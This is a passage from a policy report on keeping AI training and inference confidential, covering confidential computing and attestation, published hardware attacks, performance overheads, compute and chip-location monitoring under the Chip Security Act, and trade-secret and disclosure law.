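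People who use a chatbot directly benefit least from these designs. OpenAI's new protection against its own staff is for companies that can negotiate a contract, and Axios reports that it does not cover the free and paid consumer plans. Anthropic has separate rules for consumer conversations, and its *Privacy Policy* has allowed it to train its safety models on flagged ones, a use that EFS rules out for business customers. Yet consumers have a strong claim to confidentiality. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2025), compares personal conversations with an AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and argues that society should protect them.

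## Hiding workloads from the provider with confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect prompts, training data and weights while a program is using them, which keys held by the customer cannot do. Chips that support it keep the job in memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and they sign a statement of which software they have loaded. The customer can check this statement before sending anything secret.

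### How a protected job starts

Suppose a company rents a server with Nvidia GPUs to fine-tune a model on its customer-service records. In protected mode, the job starts like this:

1. The server's processor creates a confidential virtual machine. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. As Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain, the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. An administrator who copies the memory from outside gets only unreadable data.
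2. The GPU starts in its own protected mode. It loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. A firewall then blocks the host from the GPU's memory and most of its controls.
3. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted link. The processor usually places encrypted data in a shared area of ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer, if both chips support this. Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's generation after the H100, also encrypt the traffic they exchange with one another.
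4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The processor's report contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software and settings at launch, and a random number that the customer has just sent.
5. The customer's key server checks the reports. If they pass, it sends the decryption key to the confidential machine, which can then open the records, code and starting weights. If they fail, the provider is left with encrypted files.

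*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the check in step 5. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match an approved value, and the random number must be the one the customer sent, so that a dishonest host can't replay an old report.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is safe. A program that secretly logged every prompt would pass if someone had put its measurement on the approved list. The measurement also describes the machine at launch, so the software must prevent later additions. The AI company Cohere does this with a read-only system image and a policy that restricts which programs can run, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

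The customer still has to trust the chips. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the processor, the GPU, their firmware and Intel's attestation service among the parts its customers rely on. Some of the firmware is closed source, so outsiders cannot audit it, although attestation can confirm its version.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes an outside test of Nvidia's firewall in which researchers tried to read every field in an H100's control registers from the host. Without protection, 7.94% of the fields returned values. With it, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned something else. The researchers did not know exactly what these fields were for and asked Nvidia to explain them. An exposed field may be harmless, but customers can't judge that without documentation.

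### What the provider can still see

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* acknowledges that some information remains visible outside the protected area, including the model's name, response times, utilisation, and the timing and size of network traffic. The provider also still has its bills and power meter readings. Asad and Grunseid found that power draw was unchanged or slightly lower in protected mode, because the GPUs spent more time waiting for data. All of this information can reveal facts about a model or its users even when the contents stay hidden.

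| Information | Can the provider obtain it in protected mode? |
|---|---|
| Number of accelerators and hours of use | Yes |
| Power draw | Yes |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Yes |
| Contents of network traffic | No, if the customer encrypts it |
| GPU performance counters | No, Nvidia disables them |
| Processor performance counters | On AMD, yes; Intel restricts them |
| Code, data and weights in memory | No, unless an attack succeeds |

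Nvidia disables all performance counters on an H100 in full protected mode so that nobody can use them as a side channel. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling software stopped tracing the GPU's work, and that the GPU restricted its fine-grained timers. Nvidia offers a separate mode for developers who need to profile their code. A customer should therefore check the GPU's mode in the attestation report before releasing a key.

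Coarser readings are still available under confidential computing. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, recorded GPU utilisation, memory use and temperature during their experiments, apparently from inside the virtual machine. Readings taken there pass through software the customer controls, so a provider would need the customer's cooperation to get them and a way to detect false ones.

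### Weights on a competitor's machines

A developer that rents accelerators mainly wants to hide its weights and code from the company that owns the data center. The developer writes the software that runs inside the confidential machine, so it does not need to worry about what that software does with the data. Products for this purpose already exist, including one that the GPU cloud company Corvex launched in March 2026 for running models on other companies' clouds, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*. Corvex's product checks the hardware by attestation before it decrypts the weights.

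The arrangement needs more care when the cloud belongs to a rival developer, as when Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The rival must not control the server that releases the keys or supply the operating-system image. CoreWeave supplies the image for its customers, and if the rival did the same, its software would run inside the protected area. The developer also has to encrypt checkpoints before they reach the rival's storage, and encrypt the traffic between servers.

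Even then, the rival could see when a training run happens and how large it is, and could switch the machines off. Musk could exercise his right to take back capacity from Anthropic just as easily if the job were protected.

The problem is harder if the rival also designs the chips. A developer that rents Google's TPUs would rely on security hardware designed by a competitor, and perhaps on attestation reports signed with the competitor's own keys. An outside audit of the chip could help, but it would have to cover the signing keys as well as the design. Google avoids this problem with the Nvidia GPUs it rents from SpaceX, because neither company makes them.

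### Prompts hidden from the cloud and the model vendor

Memory encryption hides prompts from the cloud provider, but not necessarily from the model vendor. The vendor normally writes the software that processes the prompts, and that software could copy every prompt to a log. To rule this out, users need someone independent to read the published code and confirm that it produces the measurement in the attestation report.

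The vendor can publish this code while keeping its weights secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes Tinfoil, an open-source project that aims to let companies use proprietary models on private data in this way. But the protection ends when data leaves the machine. If an AI agent searches the web, its search terms go to an outside company that the attestation report does not cover.

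**Cohere** added an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on machines dedicated to one customer, on September 16, 2026. The customer's software checks the attestation report, then encrypts each prompt with a public key. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, this key is tied to the attested machine, and Cohere never receives the private key that can decrypt the prompt. The company's load balancer forwards requests but cannot read them.

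Cohere argues that a government could not force it to hand over prompts, because it has no readable copy. This is convincing for past prompts if the system works as described, but a government might order Cohere to change the software to expose future ones. Customers' software rejects any version whose measurement is not approved, but Cohere's own build process registers new measurements as approved, so the altered version could be accepted. Customers therefore need outsiders to inspect each update. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that Cohere planned to make the full serving software open source for independent auditors.

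Kerner also found it unclear whether customers could verify every request or only the machine's startup. According to Cohere's FAQ, the software checks before sending data, and every response carries a certificate. One certificate could accompany many responses, though, so a careful customer would check the verification time recorded in it. The FAQ also describes the service as a beta with separate pricing, whereas a Cohere director had told Kerner that it cost no more than the standard version.

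**OpenAI** began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites OpenAI's product page for the details that the service isolates customer data while the model runs, is in alpha and has no published price. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI is adding protected hardware for a wider launch but has not given a date.

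The pilot covers only businesses, but OpenAI may extend the idea to consumers. Its job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, describes a team working to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI" in the API, ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, its automated check for misuse. That check has to read the text, so OpenAI's promise would hold only if the checking software also ran where staff could not see its data. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues on OpenAI's behalf that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. The argument is sound in principle, but customers would have to verify both the inference software and the checking software, and OpenAI has a reason to keep the checking rules secret from people trying to evade them.

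Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the service so that a user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. But Apple makes the phones, the server chips and the operating system, so users rely on one company for nearly everything. Google and Meta run similar services, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which also lists network operators and abuse monitoring among the things users must trust.

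### Attacks on protected hardware

Confidential computing mainly defends against someone who controls the host's software, and even there it has had gaps. AMD lets the host read the processor's performance counters while a confidential machine runs, and researchers have used them to recover secret data from inside SEV-SNP machines. AMD's specification had treated using such counters to identify programs as out of scope, on the grounds that the data is sensitive and the code is not. This reasoning does not suit AI developers, whose training code may be among their most valuable secrets.

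Intel restricts access to the counters, but Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues point out in *TEEcorrelate* that this makes it harder for the host to balance its load and detect anomalies. They propose a defence for AMD machines that would keep the counters useful while making attacks harder. A similar compromise might suit workload monitoring, which also needs general patterns more than exact values.

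In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors. Someone who already controlled the host could use it to interfere with programs inside a confidential machine. AMD released patches, and customers can enforce such updates by refusing to release keys to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In autumn 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that defeats the memory protection of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX technology on servers with DDR4 memory. An attacker needs brief access to the server to install it.

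A second group, including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It requires physical access, control of the host's software and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD confidential machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected, so the customer's key server would release the customer's key to it without anyone noticing. The researchers showed that this attack also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection.

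Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks like these, and AMD said it planned no fix. That position may be reasonable for a company renting from a neutral cloud with guarded buildings, but it does not help a developer that rents from a competitor, because the competitor decides who enters the building.

The damage from one compromised server also depends on what the customer wants to hide. A server with eight B200 GPUs has almost 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. It can therefore hold a complete copy of a very large model, and an attacker who breaks into it could steal the whole model.

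If a service distributes prompts at random among 1,000 servers, a single compromised server handles only 0.1% of them. But someone who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of having at least one handled by that server.

A developer on a rival's cloud can reduce the physical risk by negotiating for locked cages, its own cameras and surprise inspections. It can also keep its most valuable model off that cloud. Confidential computing makes theft by a curious administrator much less likely, but it should not be the only protection against an owner with months of access to the machines.

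### What protection costs

Measured slowdowns under confidential computing range from less than 1% to about 40%. They depend mostly on how often a job moves data or instructions between chips, because calculations within the GPU run at nearly full speed.

In 2025, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested confidential computing in a demanding case. One H100 served three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, but it could hold only one at a time, so the software kept swapping them. The GPU completed 45% to 70% more requests without confidential computing, so the protection reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. When each request had a 40-second deadline, the GPU met it for 50% of requests with protection and 70% without. With an 80-second deadline, it met more than 90% in both cases.

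Almost all of the difference came from loading the models, because the processor had to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. Once a model had loaded, it answered requests equally fast in both modes. A service that keeps one model in memory would therefore avoid most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured an encrypted transfer rate of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so eight GPUs could load a terabyte of weights in about 12.5 seconds if nothing else slowed them down.

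Asad and Grunseid ran their own tests on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job on the same disks and GPUs, with and without protection.

| Protected job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

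Protection slows standard software much more than adapted software because it adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a task. In a simulation of a language model producing its next tokens, the processor sent about 181 tasks per step, and protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the tasks once and sent them as a bundle, the step took only 4% longer.

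Software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Training involves a lot of this traffic because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their changes to the weights. For the $246 million training run in the earlier example, a 10% to 13% cost increase would add $25 million to $32 million. The real figure could be higher, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect.

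Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but their method was careful. They discarded an early, uncontrolled result that showed a 16% slowdown for a job that protection actually slowed by 2%. Nvidia also reports "minimal" overhead for inference on its newer B300, using a model with 397 billion weights. Protection now slows inference only slightly on a well-configured server. It may still slow training at the largest scale enough for some developers to leave it off.

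### What a monitor can still check

Protected memory prevents a provider from inspecting content, even when the law requires it to. A provider required to find out which data a customer had used would have to ask the customer, because the legal exceptions in its contract would not let it read the memory. Protection also removes the temptation to open every job that a classifier flags. In the earlier example with 499 false flags, the wrongly flagged customers would keep their code private, but the provider would have less evidence to clear them or to catch the one customer that was lying.

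Compute accounting still works, because the provider can calculate the same maximum number of operations from its bills, though a protected training run may perform fewer in the same time. The provider loses the detailed counters it would need to measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

Workload classification is less certain to work on protected GPUs. Power meters and network switches are outside the protected area, and training should still produce regular rises and falls in power. But encryption delays data exchange between GPUs, which could change the timing of this pattern. A classifier trained on unprotected jobs would need testing on protected ones before a regulator relied on it.

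An approved checking program inside the protected area might solve this problem. The customer, the provider and the regulator would agree on its code, and it would run beside the training job and report one signed fact, such as whether the run had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Attestation would show that nobody had replaced the program. Bicakci proposes a similar design for agencies that use AI to score grant applications, in which the protected machine signs a record of the application, model, scoring rules and result. An auditor can then confirm which model the agency used without seeing its weights, though not that the score was fair. For a compute check, the program would also need a reliable way to count operations with the GPU's performance counters disabled, and it would have to resist interference from the customer's own code. Someone would have to combine the answers from thousands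 of servers and check that the customer had not left any out. The parties would also need to agree on who could update the program, and to verify that its answer could not carry hidden information about the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, could reduce the reliance on hardware, but Bicakci considers them to require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights.

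## Monitoring accelerators that the developer owns

When a developer owns its accelerators, no cloud provider bills it for accelerator-hours or logs what its machines do. No rental contract limits what an outsider may read either, so any limits have to come from the law, licence or agreement that allows the monitoring.

### Who can report on an owned cluster

The developer has the best records of what its accelerators were used for. Its scheduling software lists each job's start time, end time and accelerators, and its engineers know the job's purpose. But the developer could falsify any of this information. A regulator could detect later changes to the logs by collecting a hash of each day's log, since an edited log would no longer match its hash. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the jobs, but the developer could still enter false information before the log was hashed.

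The chip maker has records of how many accelerators it sold, who bought them, and their serial numbers. The developer cannot alter these records, but they go out of date when chips change owners, and they do not show how the chips are used. To learn how they are used, the chip maker needs software that the developer agrees to install.

A power supplier can estimate the size of a site from its electricity use. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 38,000 H100s in the earlier training example would draw about 53 megawatts and use about 115,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. The supplier would need to know which chips the site uses to convert this into a number of operations, because an H100 can perform about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an A100. Billing meters usually record totals every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too infrequent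 for the supplier to recognise training. The developer would struggle to alter the supplier's meter, but it could change the readings by generating some of its own power or smoothing its demand with batteries.

A landlord may also have readings for each hall or rack, delivery records and a log of who entered the building. The landlord is more independent than the developer, but might falsify records to keep a valuable tenant.

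An outside inspector could count chips, trace cables, attach meters or read code. The developer would find it hard to falsify measurements from the inspector's own equipment, but with enough warning it could stop a job or move machines. Inspection can also expose more confidential information than other monitoring methods, so the rule that gives inspectors access should specify what they may open, copy and take away.

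These sources are more useful together. If a developer reports 20,000 H100s at a site, the electricity supplier should measure a load of about 28 megawatts. If it measures 53 megawatts, and the chip maker's records show 38,000 chips delivered, the regulator has good grounds for a visit, even though it has seen no code.

### What Nvidia's fleet software collects

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs. It released the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, in 2026. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to stream readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields collected, which the table groups by type.

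| Type | What the agent sends | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU model, memory size and serial number; processor type; machine and disk identifiers | Which chips the owner has |
| Network | Machine name, public and private internet addresses, network card addresses | Approximate location, or a project's name if engineers named a machine after it |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, drivers, firmware and Nvidia's programming tools; time of last restart | How the owner maintains its machines |
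| Storage | Disk names, sizes and space used | Growth in stored data |
| Condition | Temperatures, clock speeds, slowdowns, memory and link errors | Failing or overheating parts |
| Power | Current draw, total energy, power limits | When the machines work, and how hard |
| Activity | How busy each kind of arithmetic unit is, memory use, traffic between chips | The kind of job and its approximate number of operations |

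The list has no field for code, prompts, training data or weights, but its power and activity fields cover the kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. Nvidia could probably do the same if the agent took readings often enough.

The activity fields would also improve compute accounting. Nvidia separately records how busy the chip's matrix units are with integers and with 16-bit numbers. If an H100's matrix units are busy with 16-bit numbers 34% of the time for an hour, the chip performs up to about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> 16-bit operations in that hour.

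The service is free and enrolment is voluntary. According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, owners apply to join and Nvidia reviews their applications. Owners then choose which machines to add, and can later revoke the tokens that let agents enrol.

Nvidia states that the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and that its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. The agent's code, not the hardware, determines what it collects, so an altered version with enough privilege on a server might read much more. Nvidia publishes the code, so owners can guard against this by examining each version before installing it.

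According to Nvidia's *Settings*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, though the owner can change this. With the default setting, Nvidia would hold the complete record of a 90-day training run for about nine months after the run ended. Without the service, the developer might be the only one with that record. Nvidia develops its own models, called Nemotron, and many rival developers buy its chips, so a large archive of their activity would be commercially valuable and an obvious target for legal demands.

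The agent can instead write its readings to local files or send them to another server, as Nvidia (2026) explains in the guide to its code. An inspector could examine those files on site, without Nvidia receiving them. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes how owners can also share data from the cloud service with another organisation. Nvidia intended this feature mainly for getting help from cloud providers, but an owner could in principle give a regulator the same access. Sharing applies to the whole organisation, so a regulator investigating one cluster might see every enrolled machine.

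A regulator could not simply trust the data, because the owner could leave machines out or alter the agent, which is easier when the code is published. Nvidia also runs a daily attestation check, but a pass shows only that the GPU is genuine and its configuration unaltered. The usage readings still travel through a server that the owner controls. The service offers the check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on H100s.

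### Checking where a chip is

The US government wants to know where chips are mainly because of smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software to indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not released it. An Nvidia official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and be about as precise as other internet-based location services. Fleet Intelligence's published fields include no coordinates, but a public internet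 address usually indicates the country, unless the owner routes its traffic through another country.

The delay before a reply is harder to fake than an address, because an owner can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the signals covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply.

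The reply must also come from the right chip. Nvidia puts a private signing key in each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, so another machine near the server could not answer in the GPU's place unless someone had extracted the key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

| | Location check | Workload classification |
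|---|---|---|
| Question | Could this chip be in a forbidden place? | Is this job training, inference or something else? |
| Data needed | Chip identity, signed reply, delay | Power or activity readings over time |
| How often | Perhaps once a day | At least once a second in most of the tests described earlier |
| Records from 38,000 chips in 90 days | 3.4 million | About 300 billion for power alone |
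| Other information exposed | Number of chips at each site | Timing and scale of jobs, and hints about model design |
| On protected GPUs | Should work, since it relies on the same signing technology | Less certain, because Nvidia disables detailed counters |

A location check therefore needs neither workload content nor usage readings. If an owner must install all of Fleet Intelligence to prove where its chips are, the owner discloses much more than the check requires. But a location check would not detect a forbidden customer remotely using a chip in an approved building.

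### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. As of December 5, 2026, it has not become law, but it may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on December 3, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's support as the last approval needed and expects the text within days.

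The final wording may differ from earlier versions. One of the most detailed is the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. It would require exported data center chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
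- statements from a trusted company, normally one with its headquarters in the US, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks based on delay
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, "physical security, oversight", distribution or export. The quoted words might cover a foreign landlord that guards a developer's servers. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have the requested information readily available, according to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for the committee's version.

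None of these demands requires code, prompts, weights or utilisation readings. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, and it exempts chips inside the United States. An American developer's own cluster in Texas would therefore be exempt.

The text leaves some room for broader monitoring later. It directs Commerce to study ways to detect chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", and later to examine methods of preventing unauthorised use. Detecting forbidden remote access could require user records or network logs. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops the later mechanisms, but this is weaker than a ban on collecting workload data.

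The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Foster has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's own location software makes his account plausible.

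In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could remove evidence before periodic ones. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also wants the record of chips to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Surprise visits would make the checks more reliable, and an inspector who only counts serial numbers need not see any code, data or model weights. A compulsory record is a harder choice, because anyone who stole it would learn where the world's exported AI chips are.

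### Leased buildings and single-tenant clusters

A developer may install its own accelerators in a leased building, one of many arrangements between renting a machine and owning everything. The landlord has no login and no control over the operating system, but it learns the planned size of the cluster from the lease, perhaps before the chips arrive. It may also have physical access to the machines, so the developer needs the same locked cages as it would on a rival's cloud. The developer should also have a confidentiality clause that covers power readings and entry logs, because cloud providers' promises about customer content do not apply to a lease.

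In another arrangement, one company builds a cluster and rents all of it to a single tenant, as SpaceX does with Colossus 1 for Anthropic. The building's power meter would show whether the chips were busy or idle, even though a fixed monthly fee would not, because no other customer's work hides the tenant's activity. But no other customer can spy through shared memory or links, because none uses the same servers.

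Confidentiality in such a cluster depends more on who operates the machines than on who owns them. If the tenant installs the operating system and the builder only supplies power and replaces broken parts, the tenant is in nearly the same position as a company that owns its machines and leases the building. If the builder also runs the control software, the tenant is as exposed as any other cloud customer. A regulator that asks for the cluster's "end user" should specify whether it means the builder or the tenant.

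### When owning protects secrets better

Owning the accelerators gives code, weights and prompts the most protection, because no outside operator can copy them from memory. This benefits a developer most if it would otherwise rent from a competitor. An owner can also refuse to run the chip maker's monitoring agent and can keep usage records to itself.

The timing and scale of training are harder to hide. A developer that owns its accelerators does not reveal a large run to a cloud provider, but its power supplier may still notice the run, and a landlord may see which data halls are busy. If the developer enrols in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia holds the detailed activity records that a cloud provider would otherwise have held.

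A developer that owns its accelerators could face more intrusive inspections than one that rents them. A regulator that has only the developer's word, and no cloud provider's bills to check it against, may insist on sending someone to examine logs or code. The developer could reduce that pressure by letting its power supplier report monthly energy use and having an independent auditor count its chips. These measures would reveal the scale of its business but wouldn't require access to a running job.

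Owners must also provide their own security. A large cloud company may have better guards, faster software updates and stricter limits on administrators than a small developer can afford. Moving the work off the cloud makes the weights easier to steal if one of the developer's engineers can log in to every server and copy them unnoticed.

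## Keeping disclosed information secret: trade-secret law and leaks

A developer that reports its training runs, whether on rented accelerators or its own, gives someone else a copy of information it wants to keep secret. Trade-secret law may let the developer sue a recipient who misuses that copy. It gives much less protection against a recipient who stores the copy carelessly, and in 2026 outsiders showed that they could easily get into the records of several AI companies.

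### The legal tests

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in US federal courts over stolen trade secrets. The definition it relies on, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers business, scientific and technical information in any form, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Model jury instructions in the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* add that facts an employee has memorised can qualify, so an engineer can take a trade secret without copying a file.

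*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets a similar test for the EU. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The secret can lie in the "precise configuration and assembly" of parts that are individually public, so a training script built from open-source libraries can qualify.

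Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the information. American companies may reverse-engineer a rival's product or develop the same thing independently, and EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* lists independent discovery among the lawful ways to acquire a secret in Europe. But someone who learned a secret lawfully can still break US law by disclosing or using it without consent if they had a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. This is the rule that matters most for monitoring, because providers and inspectors usually obtain their records lawfully.

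| Information | Is it secret? | Does secrecy give it value? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unless the developer publishes them | Yes, a thief could run the model without paying to train it | Protected |
| Training code | Mostly, though it may include public libraries | Yes, it shows which methods work | Protected |
| Cluster size | Often not | Sometimes, before the developer announces it | Depends on the cluster |
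| Schedule of a training run | Usually, until the model's release | Yes before release, much less afterwards | Protected for a limited time |

Developers often announce the size of their clusters to investors, and outsiders estimate the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data center sites (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). A developer would therefore struggle to claim a building's total capacity as a trade secret, but the number of accelerators it has assigned to one unreleased model could still qualify.

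Trade-secret law limits how an outsider may obtain a secret. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), a US appeals court held that photographers had used improper means when they flew over a half-built chemical plant to capture a secret process. A satellite image of a finished data center is easier to defend, because it shows roofs and cooling equipment that the owner has made no effort to hide.

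Customers who rent computing power could have trouble meeting the requirement of reasonable measures to keep information secret. If an AWS customer claimed that its training schedule was a trade secret but had no separate written term on usage records, AWS could reply that the customer had let it collect the schedule without asking for secrecy.

### Whether reporting to a regulator ends protection

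A confidential report to a regulator does not normally end trade-secret protection. The information is still not generally known, and a developer that discloses it because the law requires it has not been careless with it. But if the regulator is free to publish the report or use it to help competitors, the developer may have little left to protect.

The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The law let the EPA use those data when it considered competitors' applications, and disclose some of them to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Whether it had to pay Monsanto depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

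- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect any.
- From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and restricted how the EPA could use and disclose them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law told companies in advance how the EPA might use and disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its products.

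A law on reporting training runs would probably raise the same question. If it promised secrecy and Congress later allowed publication, developers could seek compensation for the reports they had already filed. Their claim would be weaker if the law had stated from the start that the government might publish their reports.

But developers could fairly reply that Monsanto received a licence to sell something dangerous, whereas a company that must report simply because it trains a large model receives nothing in return. Later courts have been reluctant to extend *Monsanto*. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for sellers' property.

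Winning such a case may not restore the secret, because competitors who have read a developer's training schedule will still know its contents. The Court told Monsanto to seek payment after disclosure instead of an order blocking it.

### Requests from the public

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before such commercial information could be withheld. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each grocery store received in food stamps every year. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily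 and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, but it left open whether that assurance is essential.

A list of accelerator hours by customer closely resembles the list of sales by store in *Argus Leader*. Under that decision, an agency could probably withhold the list if the developers had kept their totals private and the agency had promised secrecy. A developer that had publicly announced the size of its training run would have a weaker case.

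Competitive harm has since partly returned to the test. Under a 2016 amendment, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Exemption 4 protects the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. An agency might therefore be able to withhold the schedule of a current run but have to release it several years later, when nobody could profit from it.

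This test fits awkwardly when a compute provider files the report. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify the submitter before releasing confidential business information. That notice would go to the provider, whose interests may differ from the developer's and who might not object or tell the developer. A reporting rule should therefore require the agency to notify the developer as well.

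The Defend Trade Secrets Act would not fill this gap, because its chapter of the US Code leaves officials free to make lawful disclosures under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress can give stronger protection by exempting a whole class of records from disclosure. US export-control law already does this for licence applications, unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

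### Confidentiality in the EU AI Act and SB 53

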